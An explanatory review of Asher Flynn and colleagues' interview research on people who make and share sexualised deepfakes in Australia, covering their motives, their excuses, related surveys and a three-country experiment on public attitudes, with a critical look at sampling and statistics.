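# Asher Flynn's research on people who make and share sexualised deepfakes

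## What did Asher Flynn study, and whom did she interview?

Asher Flynn is a criminologist who studies how people use digital technology to commit sexual and gendered violence. She is a Vice-Chancellor's Distinguished Professor at Monash University in Melbourne and a chief investigator at the Australian Research Council Centre of Excellence for the Elimination of Violence Against Women, where she leads the work on technology. She also leads a project on sexualised deepfakes in Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom, with Anastasia Powell of RMIT University in Melbourne, Asia Eaton of Florida International University and Adrian Scott of Goldsmiths, University of London. The Australian Research Council, a public funding body, is paying for the project from September 2023 to September 2027. Flynn has also advised Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, and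 sits on a women's safety board at Meta.

The four have used both an experiment and interviews to study the subject. Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) tested public attitudes by varying the victim's race and gender and asking 1,925 adults in the three countries about blame and harm. For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had made and shared such images, as well as victims.

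### What counts as sexualised deepfake abuse

A deepfake is a picture, video or recording that someone has made or altered with AI so that it seems to show a real person. Sexualised deepfake abuse means using AI or other digital tools to create, share, or threaten to create or share, a nude or sexual image of someone without their consent. Any one of these acts is enough, so a person commits the abuse even if they make an image and show it to nobody, or threaten to make one and never do.

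Sexualised deepfakes came to public attention in 2017, when a Reddit user posted videos that put the faces of famous women on the bodies of pornographic performers. Since then, developers have released nudify apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude.

Researchers class making and sharing sexualised deepfakes as a form of image-based sexual abuse, which covers taking, creating, sharing or threatening to share intimate images without consent, whether the images are real or fake. Most of the older research on this abuse concerns real pictures, such as a photo sent to a partner who then passes it on. A deepfake can be made from a holiday photo on a social media profile, so a person who has never taken or sent a nude photo can still be a target.

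The study covers a bit more than the word "deepfake" suggests. Flynn and colleagues introduce the subject as images altered with AI, but in the interviews they also accepted images altered with digital tools or software, and the person shown could be a friend or a celebrity. One of the ten perpetrators described altering pictures that were already sexual.

### The 2019 survey

In 2019, before the interviews, Flynn and other researchers surveyed 6,109 people aged 16 to 64 about image-based sexual abuse, roughly two thousand each in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Flynn, Powell, Scott and Elena Cama published the results on faked and altered images in *Deepfakes and Digitally Altered Imagery Abuse* (2022).

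Just over 14% of respondents reported that someone had created, shared or threatened to share "a digitally altered image representing them in a nude or sexualized way", as Flynn and colleagues later put it. About 8% admitted doing this to someone else. Men were more likely than women to admit it, and younger people more likely than older ones. The motives in that earlier work were harm, control and humour.

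*Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024), a British survey paper that reviews the earlier evidence, breaks the 14% down: 11.3% reported creation, 10.4% sharing and 10.1% threats to share. These total far more than 14%, so the typical target reported two or more forms. The interview study later added a category for threats to create an image, which the survey lacked. Men also reported being targeted more often than women did, although the field mostly treats this as abuse of women by men.

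The phrase "digitally altered" includes images made without AI, such as a face pasted onto another body with ordinary photo-editing software, which was still an obvious method for an amateur in 2019. The 8% is therefore not a count of people who had used deepfake tools. Sippy and colleagues also warn that the technology has advanced so much since 2019 that the figures may be out of date.

The 8% figure may not be reliable even for 2019. *Perpetration of image-based sexual abuse*, a companion paper by Powell, Scott and colleagues on the same respondents, describes the method. A commercial panel company sent 64,241 invitations, and 9.5% of those invited took part. They answered yes or no to a list of things they might ever have done. At least one form of image-based sexual abuse, with real or fake images, was admitted by 17.5% of respondents. Nearly half of these people, or 7.8% of all respondents,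 admitted all three forms in the survey (taking or creating, sharing, and threatening). People who commit this kind of abuse may tend to commit all three forms, which is roughly how the researchers read the pattern. But some respondents in online panels tick "yes" down a list without much thought, and a few hundred of them would push up the rate for any rare behaviour. Yes/no answers alone can't separate the two explanations.

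Newer surveys that ask narrower questions give lower numbers. In 2024 Sippy and colleagues asked 1,403 British adults, sampled to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity, whether they had ever made a deepfake for any purpose, including jokes and education, and only 8% had. The 2019 figure for making or misusing sexual fakes was just as high, which would be odd unless it included a lot of plain photo editing or some careless answers. A 2026 survey by Umbach and colleagues, which *Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* (2026) summarises, asked specifically about AI-made images and found that 3.2% of adults in three countries had created, shared or threatened to share them. The countries and questions differ, so this isn't evidence of a fall, but it suggests that the 2019 figure is a poor guide to how many people now commit the abuse with AI.

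### How the interviews worked

Surveys like these reveal little about how someone goes from having an idea for a fake image to sharing it in a group chat, or how they explain it to themselves afterwards, so Flynn's team conducted long interviews.

The team interviewed adults across Australia in June 2024. Few people who have committed sexual abuse answer advertisements, and recruiting through social media brings privacy problems, so the team hired a recruitment company. The company wrote to people on its database who had agreed to hear about research. Nobody knows how many invitations it sent. Thirty-three people replied that they were over 18 and had either committed the abuse or experienced it. Flynn clarified their eligibility, and 25 agreed to an interview. Ten were perpetrators and fifteen were victims. All received a small payment.

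The interviews took place over Zoom. Because the subject was the misuse of people's images, the researchers offered only audio, with or without text chat, and every participant chose audio alone. Interviews lasted between half an hour and an hour, with an average of 48 minutes. Two female professors and a male research assistant with experience of behaviour-change programmes for perpetrators conducted them. Where possible, they matched interviewer and participant by gender, because men in the team's earlier research had given male interviewers more detail about the harm they had done.

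Perpetrators discussed what they had made, where they got the original pictures, whom they had chosen and why, whether they had thought at the time that it might do harm, and whether they knew the police could charge them. Victims answered parallel questions, including why they thought the other person had done it. The paper does not link any of the fifteen victims to any of the ten perpetrators, so a victim's explanation of a motive is a guess about somebody the researchers never met. It may well be a good guess, particularly where the person was an ex-partner, but it is a different kind of evidence from a perpetrator's own account.

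Flynn then read the transcripts, removed identifying details and led the coding, which means labelling passages and grouping the labels into themes. Powell reviewed the scheme. Some labels came from the transcripts and others from existing theory, including male peer support theory, the idea that some men's friendships encourage and excuse the abuse of women. This is a normal way to do qualitative research, but it means the authors had already used male peer support theory to help sort the data when they concluded that the theory fit. Outsiders can't recode the transcripts because the ethics approval bars the team from sharing them.

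Flynn and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first peer-reviewed research to report interviews with perpetrators and victims of sexualised deepfake abuse. In its press release, *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse*, Monash University calls the research "the first of its kind to include interviews with both perpetrators and victims", without limiting the claim to peer-reviewed work or to what the researchers know of. The paper's more careful wording is preferable because the eSafety Commissioner has published interviews with perpetrators of image-based abuse more broadly.

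### The ten perpetrators

Eight of the ten perpetrators interviewed were men and two were women. Six described themselves as heterosexual, two as same-sex attracted and two as bisexual; six were White and four Asian. They were between 22 and 53 years old, with a mean age of 36.9, although the 2019 survey had found the behaviour more common among the young. The study excluded anyone under 18, so it did not cover schoolboys like those in the best-known news stories.

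All ten had created and shared images, and one had also threatened to share them. Seven said they had also abused real intimate images. None had been punished by a court or police force, unlike the convicted offenders a researcher might find in a prison or treatment programme. This also means the study relies on their own accounts, and the paper doesn't describe checking those accounts against messages, records or the images themselves.

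The victims, aged 18 to 49, included eleven women and four men. Nine said someone had created an image of them, eight said someone had shared one, eight said someone had threatened to create one, and seven said someone had threatened to share one.

### What a sample like this can show

Flynn's team sorted what they heard from ten people into four motives: money, curiosity, causing harm, and peer reinforcement, meaning the pursuit of laughter, praise or standing among friends. Interviews with ten people can show that a motive exists. If a man says he made a fake to impress his friends, then at least one person has done it for that reason, or believes he has, and anyone designing a prevention campaign has a specific motive to address. The interviews can also show how motives mix in one person and how people explain their own reasoning.

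The interviews can't show how common each motive is among perpetrators at large. Even if the ten perpetrators had been chosen at random, which they were not, and five had named the same motive, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 19% to 81%. A sample of ten could also miss some motives entirely. A motive that drives a fifth of all perpetrators would be absent from about 11% of random samples that size, and one that drives a twentieth would be absent from more than half. The team did reach saturation, the point where further interviews stop adding new themes, but only for the sort of person who signs up.

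The interviewees were people on a research company's list who were willing to admit sexual abuse to a stranger, more or less over the phone. People who feel deep shame probably stayed away, and presumably people who run extortion schemes for a living did too. People who think of the whole thing as a joke have less reason to hide, so they may be over-represented.

The most important gap in the sample is people who make images and keep them to themselves. Creating an image was enough to qualify for the study, but all ten perpetrators interviewed had also shared theirs. Flynn and colleagues suggest that, because they all went on to share, they were motivated by more than curiosity. That holds for these ten, but it can't be extended to perpetrators in general, because the sample may have missed everyone who was only curious. Surveys of victims don't fill this gap, because people usually don't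 know that an image of them exists if its creator never shares it.

Flynn and her co-authors write that their small, non-random sample cannot represent Australia or anywhere else, and that they may have missed some forms of the abuse by relying on self-reports. They had few cases involving partners or ex-partners, only two female perpetrators and four male victims, and no transgender or non-binary participants. They ask readers to treat these numbers as a product of recruitment, not as evidence about who commits or suffers the abuse. But elsewhere in the paper they compare their results with the 2019 survey and report more abuse by strangers and friends, and less by partners. By their own reasoning, that difference might only reflect who answered the company's invitation.

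In June 2024, the Australian government was debating a bill to make sharing sexualised deepfakes without consent a federal crime, which later became law. Flynn and her co-authors think the debate may also have affected how willing people were to talk. The most likely effect is that some perpetrators kept quiet, perhaps those with the most to lose, but interviews with the 25 people who agreed to speak can't confirm this.

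## Why did people say they made and shared the images?

Flynn and colleagues sorted the reasons they heard into four motives: money, curiosity, causing harm and peer reinforcement. Victims and perpetrators both described the last two, but only victims mentioned money and only perpetrators mentioned curiosity. Several people gave more than one reason, which is normal for this kind of abuse. Parton and Rogers (2025) note in *The predictors, motivations and characteristics of image-based sexual abuse* that earlier researchers have rarely found a single motive.

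### Money

Four of the fifteen victims described sextortion, in which someone threatens to share sexual images unless the victim pays or complies. Zainab (all names are pseudonyms) had a friendly video call with a woman she had met on Facebook. Afterwards she received fake sexual images and videos of herself, with a threat to send them to her Facebook friends if she didn't pay. A caller tried to get Lincoln to undress, but he refused and hung up. Someone then took pictures from his social media account, turned them into fake nudes and demanded money. He refused to pay, and at least one of his friends received the images.

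Lincoln's refusal to undress would once have left a blackmailer with little to use. With a deepfake, an ordinary profile picture is enough.

Victims usually have to guess why someone targeted them, but a demand for money leaves little doubt. The four cases don't show who the blackmailers were or how they justified themselves, and none of the ten perpetrators said they did it for money. The Australian broadcaster ABC wrongly reported in *Study reveals motivations of deepfake image abuse perpetrators* (NZCity, 2025) that "perpetrator interviews suggested most offending was motivated by money, or sextortion", along with the other three motives. *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers*, in the university's magazine Monash Lens, also lists money among the "perpetrator motivations". This is defensible, since the victims were describing what perpetrators wanted, but a reader could easily assume that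 the perpetrators had said it themselves.

People can also earn money from fakes without blackmailing anyone. Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026), in *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI. They recruited from online communities that ban non-consensual images, but three of the 28 said they had made some. One of them did it as a paid job, using photos of a real person supplied by a client. Two other interviewees had turned down paid requests for such images, including one from a customer who wanted images of a relative. Flynn's team reports no cases like these.

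### Causing harm

In Flynn's interviews, revenge came up as a motive only between partners or ex-partners, or after one person had rejected another. One interviewee, Eugene, created profiles on three dating apps posing as his ex, who had cheated on him and left him. He took photos from the man's Facebook page, avoided any that someone could trace back to him, and used AI to turn them into sexual images. He kept these in private folders on the apps and gave access to anyone who got in touch. "I just wanted a little bit of revenge," he told the interviewer, adding that he wouldn't do it to just anyone. He said he had been very angry, but his care over the photos suggests a fair amount of planning.

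Jesse had been involved with a woman who worked for him. When the relationship ended, he sent fake sexual images of her to chat groups connected with their workplace, and to another group that included her adult daughter. He said he had felt out of control and had known he might hurt her.

Stella, one of the victims, thought her ex-partner wanted to humiliate her in front of her family because she was leaving him. "It was about control," she said. Zara, another victim, had turned down a male friend, who then threatened to make fake nudes of her and tell people she had sent them to him. She thought he wanted revenge, but also to feel powerful and make her feel helpless.

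The perpetrators talked about getting even, while the victims talked more about power. Both could be right, since they were describing different cases. But "revenge" is also more flattering to a perpetrator, because it implies that the other person started it. Neither Eugene nor Jesse described what he had done as partner violence or coercive control.

### Peer reinforcement

Luca made fake images and videos for bucks' parties, the Australian name for stag or bachelor parties. They showed male friends in sexual situations with other men, and he put some of the images on T-shirts. He called it "a bit of a stitch up" and said he liked being the centre of attention. Idris made a fake of a male friend because he thought people would laugh. Others were already teasing the friend for "acting a bit gay". Both jokes rely on the idea that being gay is embarrassing.

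Women were targets too. Ashanti, one of the victims, thought the man who targeted her wanted to humiliate her and to "get a laugh" out of his friends.

Louis wanted a different kind of approval. His friends were "in awe" of his fakes and asked him how he made them. He said he mainly felt proud of the image, and that nobody told him not to send it.

Seven of the ten perpetrators had also abused real intimate images, and Louis compared the two experiences. When he shared real pictures of women he had picked up, he was showing off a conquest ("It's a trophy"), and his friends gave him high fives. A fake doesn't prove a conquest, so his friends admired the workmanship instead. Flynn and colleagues compare this with research by Hall, Hearn and Lewis on upskirting (secretly taking pictures up someone's skirt), in which men also praised each other's "craftsmanship".

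Luca drew less of a distinction between real and fake images. He had shared real pictures to "be one of the boys", and he described the fakes as another way to perform for the same group.

Flynn and colleagues treat the overlap with real images as further evidence of peer reinforcement, but it is weak evidence. Someone might abuse both real and fake images to please his friends, because he is angry with an ex, or because he doesn't care about consent. An overlap of seven out of ten is compatible with all of these. What Louis and Luca said about their friends is much better evidence.

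Flynn and her colleagues also present peer reinforcement as new since their 2019 survey, which found motives of harm, control and humour. But Luca and Idris would both have fitted under humour, so peer reinforcement is partly a renaming of that earlier finding. The interviews do add that the joke seemed worth making because there was an audience for it.

Publicity for the study linked this motive to youth. In Monash University's press release, Flynn says that making and sharing these images is normalised "among some young men", and NZCity dropped the word "some". The matching sentence in the paper refers to "certain male peer groups" and doesn't mention age. The perpetrators were 37 on average, and the oldest was 53. A few may have been remembering when they were younger, since Louis mentioned university when he described sharing real pictures. Younger adults admit to this abuse more often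 in surveys, so Flynn's statement may well be true, but these interviews are weak evidence for it.

### Curiosity, and how easy the tools were

Nova described getting an idea, wanting to "see what's possible", and then feeling "a little God like buzz" at having made the image. Nova and the others were curious about the process. Flynn and colleagues distinguish this from the mostly sexual curiosity that other researchers have found among young people who share nudes.

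Many of the perpetrators remarked on how easy it was to make the images. Malik called it "quite a simple task", and found this surprising and "quite scary". Deon, who used AI tools in his job, said he got involved partly because he saw how powerful they were.

When deepfakes are easy to make, even a weak motive can be enough. Someone who is only curious might spend five minutes making one, but is unlikely to spend weeks learning to edit images. Flynn described a "slippery slope" to the ABC, in which people investigated what might be possible, then made harmful images, shared them with friends and got encouragement. She also told Monash Lens that the new AI tools, combined with a growing acceptance of deepfakes in general, give "access and motivation to a broader range of people". Her example of that acceptance was face-swapping, which many people regard as harmless fun.

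Several perpetrators said in interviews that they started out of interest in the technology. The interviews give weaker support to the claim that easy tools draw in people who would otherwise never have abused anyone, because showing that would require knowing what those people had done before. Seven of the ten perpetrators had also abused real images, but Flynn and colleagues don't report which came first. If the real images did, most of this group had already abused someone before they tried a deepfake tool.

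Curiosity was especially common among perpetrators aged 35 and over. Osmar said that growing up without this technology made it more interesting and "more tempting to do now". That explanation is plausible, but the pattern involves only a handful of people and could easily be chance.

Flynn and colleagues say that curiosity was rarely the whole motive, because everyone went on to share what they had made. This makes sense because someone who only wants to know whether a tool works finds out as soon as the image appears, and needs another reason to send it to a group chat. But that reason may be as small as wanting to show friends a surprising new trick, which is not far from curiosity.

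This motive is also somewhat at odds with the praise that Louis received. If the task was as simple as Malik and Deon said, it's odd that Louis's friends were so impressed. Perhaps he took more trouble than the others, or perhaps his friends had never tried the tools. If they hadn't, the admiration should fade as more people find out how little skill it takes. The interviews took place in June 2024, so people may already be less impressed than they were then.

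### What a larger survey found

Umbach and colleagues' 2026 survey is a better guide to which motives are common, because they asked 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States whether they had committed the abuse and, if so, why. Hedrih (2026) summarises the results for the psychology news site PsyPost in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*.

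Umbach's team asked about making and sharing separately. People most often said that they had made images to experiment with the technology and to show off. The most common explanation for sharing was "for fun/as a joke". Minorities gave the other two motives:

| Reason | People who made images | People who shared images |
|---|---|---|
| To destroy the target's reputation | 22% | 26% |
| Financial gain | 12% | 20% |

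These answers include all four of Flynn's motives, if we count experimenting as curiosity, and showing off and joking as peer reinforcement. Perpetrators themselves cite money as a motive here, although Hedrih doesn't specify whether they were blackmailing people or selling images. The results also fit Flynn's view of curiosity, because people tended to make an image for one reason and share it for another, more social one.

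However, perpetrators in the survey most often targeted current or former sexual partners, but Flynn's team heard about few such cases. This supports the team's warning that its recruitment may have missed them. People in the survey also reported sharing fakes of men (56%) more often than fakes of women (41%), so the male targets in Luca's and Idris's stories may not be unusual.

Reddit posts show a very different pattern. Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, examined 134 posts in which perpetrators, victims or bystanders described a specific case. About 86% of the posts mentioned a female victim, and fewer than 2% a male one. People are probably less likely to ask Reddit for advice about a stag-night prank than about fake nudes they found on a boyfriend's laptop. Men who did something worse to a woman may also be less willing to admit it in a survey.

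The survey's overall rate of people admitting the abuse was 3.2%, although the plain average of the three countries' rates is 4.1%. The rates were 6.1% in the United Kingdom, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States, with about 2,400 respondents in each country. Döring and Le (2026) also give 3.2%, so the figure isn't Hedrih's mistake. Umbach's team probably weighted the results by population, which would make the American rate count for most of the total. Weighting the three rates by each country's approximate population does give 3.2%, and Henry (2024), one of Umbach's co-authors, weighted an earlier survey of ten countries this way in *Sextortion*. If so, the overall figure mainly reflects the United States, where the rate was less than half the British one.

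Judging by the country rates, only about 300 survey respondents admitted the abuse, so careless answers could badly distort the percentages for motives. If 1% of all respondents had ticked "yes" without reading the question, they would make up about 70 of those 300. They would presumably have ticked reasons at random too, which would inflate the rarer ones, such as money. The leading reasons are probably more reliable than the exact percentages for the rarer ones.

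### The missing motive: sexual gratification

Sexual gratification is not among Flynn's four themes, though it is an obvious reason to make a sexual image of someone. The Monash press release mentions perpetrators who wanted to "sexualise" the person in the image, but the paper has no such theme. Hedrih doesn't list sexual gratification among the leading reasons for making or sharing images either, but lists it as the second most common reason for deliberately viewing them, after curiosity. It would be strange if it hardly mattered to the people who make the images.

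Other researchers have found makers who report sexual gratification as a motive. The three people in Mink and colleagues' study who had made non-consensual images gave it as a motive, along with boredom, status in their online community and pay. None of them described wanting to hurt anyone. Le and Döring examined two Reddit discussions that perpetrators had started. In one, a man wrote that he made fakes of his friends for his own arousal, felt addicted to it and had given up ordinary pornography. In the other, a man wrote that after a romantic rejection he had made fakes of a woman he knew, and that he felt terribly guilty about it. He said he had neither shared nor kept them.

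Nobody can check these posts, or tell from two discussions chosen for their detail how common the motive is. Like Eugene and Jesse, the second man had experienced rejection, but he apparently showed the images to nobody, so public humiliation can't have been his aim.

The interview setting may have kept sexual gratification out of Flynn's results. It's probably easier to tell an interviewer over an audio call that you played a prank, or even that you wanted revenge, than that you were aroused by a fake picture of a friend. Mink's interviewees did talk about sexual gratification, but they had volunteered to discuss making sexual content, whereas Flynn's had volunteered as people who had committed abuse. Even so, Mink and colleagues expected under-reporting, and one of their three perpetrators later tried to take back the admission.

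It's also possible that arousal didn't matter much to these ten people. Luca's pranks on his friends don't sound motivated by arousal, and Eugene could get his revenge without it. But who was in the sample probably matters more. Every perpetrator Flynn's team interviewed had shared their fakes, and someone who makes fakes for his own arousal doesn't need to show them to anyone.

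## How did they excuse what they had done?

The perpetrators in Flynn's study commonly accepted that sexualised deepfakes can do harm, but said their own had not. Malik could see that a fake might be "quite compromising" for some people, but said of his own, "it was fine. It was quite funny." Idris thought a fake was harmful if someone made it look real and spread it to damage a person's reputation, and harmless if it was clearly a joke. His own fake of a friend was harmless by that test.

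Flynn still treats this as a central finding. In *A decade of digital harm*, a Monash University press release for a May 2026 lecture, she describes "a profound disconnect" between recognising that such behaviour is harmful and "perpetrators acknowledging their own actions". She has seen the same disconnect in her research on workplace harassment.

### Five kinds of excuse

To explain the disconnect, Flynn and colleagues turn to a theory about teenage crime. In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) tried to explain why young people break laws they believe in. They argued that many delinquents feel guilty, admire honest people and won't steal from their friends, which would be odd if they thought stealing was right. They were responding to some criminologists of the time, who thought delinquents had a moral code opposite to everyone else's. Sykes and Matza also argued that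 most rules have exceptions. Soldiers kill in war, for example, and the criminal law allows defences such as self-defence. Delinquents add exceptions of their own, which Sykes and Matza called techniques of neutralisation and sorted into five kinds.

Denying responsibility means blaming something outside your control. Flynn and colleagues count remarks about how easy the tools were as examples, but this stretches the definition. Malik found the task surprisingly simple, which doesn't mean he denied it was his fault. Jesse's claim that he felt "out of control" is a clearer example.

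Denying injury means saying that nobody got hurt, as Malik and Idris did. This excuse has the best support in the interviews, but it may sometimes have been true. The researchers didn't speak to the people in those images. Luca's friends may have enjoyed the stag-party T-shirts or only pretended to. Flynn and colleagues suggest that men may hide their hurt to avoid looking weak. This is plausible, but it means that a friend's laughter doesn't show whether he was hurt.

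Denying the victim means saying the person deserved it or had no right to complain. Eugene said his ex "deserved this" for cheating on him. Deon belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and passed around pictures of one member's ex-girlfriend. They had taken the pictures from her account on OnlyFans, a subscription site where many people sell sexual images of themselves. A couple of members objected, but the rest agreed that she was "fair game" because she had put the pictures online herself. Deon called the editing "pretty immature, but not harmful". Sykes and Matza had also used the phrase "fair game", for the people delinquents consider acceptable targets. Sykes and Matza thought it was easier to disregard a victim who was absent or unknown, and Deon admitted that the group "didn't really see her side of it".

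Appealing to higher loyalties means putting friends or family ahead of the law. Flynn and colleagues apply this to perpetrators who wanted to fit in with their friends. But Sykes and Matza had in mind someone torn between two duties, such as a boy who won't inform on a friend. They summed up the excuse as "I didn't do it for myself," whereas Luca liked being the centre of attention, so he was doing it at least partly for himself.

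Flynn and colleagues define this kind of excuse more loosely, as a claim to serve a higher purpose, which lets them include Jesse, who called the fakes of his ex "art". He may only have been choosing a flattering word, and he went on to talk about how much reaction the images got. The researchers also include retaliation for past wrongs, which Sykes and Matza classed as denying the victim.

Condemning the condemners means attacking one's critics, as when a teenager says that the police are corrupt. Flynn and colleagues found little of this, though some perpetrators suggested that it was oversensitive to call their behaviour abuse. No court or police force had punished any of the ten, so they had few critics to attack.

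These disagreements over labels don't change what the perpetrators said, but they would make it hard to tell which excuses were common, and Flynn and colleagues don't report how often each one came up.

People use neutralisation when they accept a rule but want to break it anyway, so the idea may not fit Deon. When he said of editing someone's OnlyFans pictures, "I don't see it as a problem," he may have been excusing himself, or he may simply not believe that it's wrong.

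### Softer words and shared blame

Flynn and colleagues also use moral disengagement, a psychological theory of how people do harm without feeling guilty. It overlaps heavily with Sykes and Matza's list, since both include blaming the victim and playing down the harm, but it adds three things.

People give the act a softer name, as when perpetrators talked of "just having fun" and "sharing a joke". Jesse's "art" fits better here than under higher loyalties. People also compare what they did with something worse, as Idris did when he contrasted jokes with malicious fakes. And they spread the blame, in this study to pressure from friends and to the AI tools. When 20 people are editing and forwarding pictures, as in Deon's group, each of them can feel that he did very little.

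The fit with moral disengagement adds little evidence, though, because it rests on the same interviews and often on the same remarks. For example, Idris's distinction between jokes and malice counts as a favourable comparison in moral disengagement and as denying injury in the other theory.

### Friends who approve

Male peer support theory is about where such attitudes come from. The criminologist Walter DeKeseredy proposed it in 1988 and later developed it with Martin Schwartz. They argued that some men's friends encourage the abuse of women by giving advice, by pressuring one another to conform, or just by spending time together in places where abusive attitudes are normal. A man can also turn to his friends when he has trouble in a relationship, and their support may make him more abusive.

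Several interviews match this well, such as Louis's account of his admiring friends. After his break-up, Jesse used video-editing apps that a friend paid for. Flynn and colleagues add that men mentioned their male friends when answering many questions, including those about harm.

The theory was about men who abuse women, but Luca and Idris made fakes of male friends. Flynn and colleagues extend it using the sociologist Raewyn Connell's work on masculinity, in which men gain status by dominating people they see as weak or feminine. When Idris's friends laughed at a fake of a man they already teased for seeming gay, they were also confirming that they were not like him. On this view, mocking a man as gay and sharing a fake of a woman serve the same purpose for the group. Flynn and colleagues also suggest that some men join in to avoid becoming the next target, which is plausible, but they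 quote nobody who gave this as a reason.

The extension makes sense of Idris's case, and probably Luca's. It explains less about Eugene, who seems to have acted alone, or about the two female perpetrators. Some fit between the theory and the data was to be expected, since the theory had helped shape the coding.

### Did the excuse come first?

Sykes and Matza thought that people often excused a crime to themselves before committing it, and that the excuse made the crime possible. Flynn's interviews can't establish this, because the perpetrators were all describing things they had already done. The interviewers also asked them whether they had considered at the time that they might do harm, which invites people to defend themselves.

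Deon's story comes closest to showing an excuse made at the time. If he remembers correctly, some members of the group objected, and the others overruled them, saying the woman had posted the pictures herself. But other research has found little evidence that people excuse a crime before they first commit it. Many criminologists now think excuses matter more for whether someone offends again.

Perpetrators gave very similar excuses in earlier interviews. *Understanding the attitudes and motivations of adults who engage in image-based abuse*, a 2019 report by Mortreux, Kellard and colleagues for the eSafety Commissioner, drew on interviews with 16 adults and with 12 professionals who deal with perpetrators, such as police officers and psychologists. The researchers found that perpetrators showed little remorse, played down what they had done and often blamed the victim. One man, who had sent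 a friend a sexual video of his then wife, felt that sharing it with one person "as opposed to possibly millions" was "a little bit of a line in the sand". Another man said of intimate photos that "once they're taken, they're out there", which is close to Deon's reasoning. These cases involved real pictures, so the excuses don't depend on the image being fake.

This is useful support for Flynn's findings but isn't independent, because she was one of the four authors. Only 13 of the 16 admitted abusing images. Two others said they had been accused of it, and one had only thought about it. Perpetrators also tended to describe fairly mild cases, such as showing a friend an explicit picture that a stranger had sent on a dating app, so it's not surprising if they felt little remorse.

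Some perpetrators had regrets. One said they would ask for consent first if they could do it over. Most of those who had shared pictures of identifiable people said they wouldn't do it again. But some said they probably would share intimate images again, even after learning that it was illegal. We'd expect this if excuses help people to keep doing it.

Powell and colleagues tested this more broadly in the 2019 survey, asking respondents how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, with 12 statements that minimised the harm of image-based sexual abuse or excused the people who commit it. Each extra point went with 36% higher odds of having committed some form of the abuse, after allowing for gender, online dating and several other characteristics. If that holds across the scale, someone three points higher would have about two and a half times the odds.

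However, this is only a correlation, and people who have abused someone have an obvious reason to decide afterwards that it does little harm. Careless answers may also have inflated the link. The average score was only 2.5, and someone ticking boxes at random would usually have scored higher and also admitted to abuse.

Powell and colleagues measured victim-blaming separately, with six other statements. Perpetrators scored differently from everyone else, but the scores no longer helped predict who had committed abuse once the researchers accounted for other characteristics. The average score was 3.8 out of 7, so a fair amount of victim-blaming must have come from people who had never abused anyone. Plenty of non-perpetrators may therefore accept Deon's excuse.

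### Victims and police

Some victims played down the abuse too. Emilia thought the man responsible had meant it as "a very stupid joke that went too far". Ashanti pointed out that she was never physically harmed, although she also felt the man was holding her "hostage" with the photos. Talia said, "it's not like they're bashing you."

Flynn and colleagues think this may be a way of coping. It certainly isn't the same as what the perpetrators were doing. Emilia said clearly that the joke wasn't funny. Talia said the lack of physical violence made things worse, because it left her wondering whether the person was really bad.

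Three victims tried to report the abuse to the police, who took no action. Kim reported it twice, and officers advised her to change her phone number. Officers told Talia to delete the photo, and she came away believing they "didn't think it was a big enough deal". Page never reported it, thinking that it wasn't serious enough and that the police probably wouldn't care.

Three cases, told only from the victims' side, are weak evidence of how police usually respond. Flynn and colleagues argue more generally that the absence of consequences made perpetrators see the abuse as less harmful. That's reasonable, but only one of the ten perpetrators mentioned a threat to involve the police, and it came to nothing. The others may never have thought about the police.

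### How the public judges the same act

The team also tested whether people who aren't involved minimise the harm, and whether this depends on who the victim is. Eaton, Scott and colleagues ran the experiment in November 2024 with 1,925 adults, about a third each from the US, the UK and Australia, and reported it in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*. Each participant saw one of six AI-generated nude images of a Black, East Asian or white man or woman, none of whom was a real person. Participants had to imagine that someone had taken a clothed photo from social media, used an app to turn it into a fake nude and shared it on the same site.

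They then rated the victim's blame, the perpetrator's responsibility and the harm to the victim, separately for making the image and for sharing it. The scale ran from 1 to 5. These were the average ratings by country and by the participant's gender:

| Rating | US | UK | Australia | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's blame, making | 2.58 | 2.26 | 2.32 | 2.37 | 2.41 |
| Victim's blame, sharing | 2.71 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.34 | 2.61 |
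| Perpetrator's responsibility, making | 4.16 | 4.41 | 4.45 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Perpetrator's responsibility, sharing | 4.26 | 4.52 | 4.51 | 4.47 | 4.39 |
| Harm to victim, making | 3.96 | 4.17 | 4.19 | 4.23 | 3.98 |
| Harm to victim, sharing | 4.00 | 4.23 | 4.22 | 4.28 | 4.01 |

Americans blamed victims more than people in the other two countries did, held perpetrators less responsible and saw less harm. Men saw less harm than women and held perpetrators slightly less responsible. All these differences were small. The participant's gender explained 3–4% of the variation in harm ratings, and country explained 1–3% of the variation in each rating.

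Eaton and colleagues report no significant difference in how much men and women blamed the victim. The average scores for men and women were almost the same for making the image but 0.27 points apart for sharing it. A gap that size would normally be highly significant in a sample this large, so either the averages or the test result must contain a mistake. It's therefore not safe to conclude that men blamed victims no more than women did.

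The victim's gender made no significant difference to blame or responsibility, but participants thought women suffered more than men. Their average ratings of harm were 4.17 for women and 4.04 for men when the image was made, and 4.22 and 4.07 when it was shared. Eaton and colleagues report that gender explained 2% of the variation in these ratings, but their test statistics imply just under 1%. So participants took harm to men a little less seriously, which might make it slightly easier for someone like Luca to treat a fake of a male friend as a joke.

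The victim's race had no overall effect, but Americans saw less harm in making a fake of the Black woman (3.78) than of the East Asian woman (4.05) or the white woman (4.11). The researchers had predicted this before they collected the data, which makes a fluke less likely. They had also predicted that Americans would see less harm in sharing a fake of the Black woman and would blame her more, but they found neither.

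One of the statements about blame was that people who post a photo online give up the right to decide whether someone makes a deepfake of it. Deon said much the same about the woman on OnlyFans. The average blame rating was below the midpoint of the scale in all three countries, and the average harm rating was about 4 out of 5, so the typical participant didn't share his view. But the participants were judging a stranger. Malik and Idris also agreed that deepfakes could be harmful when other people made them, and might well have given the same answers.

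## What does Flynn think would prevent it, and is there evidence that it would?

Flynn and her co-authors want clearer criminal laws but argue that criminal law isn't enough. They also want governments to make deepfake tools harder to find and to teach people about the abuse. Some of these proposals come directly from the interviews, while others are based on other research or on a view about what the law should forbid.

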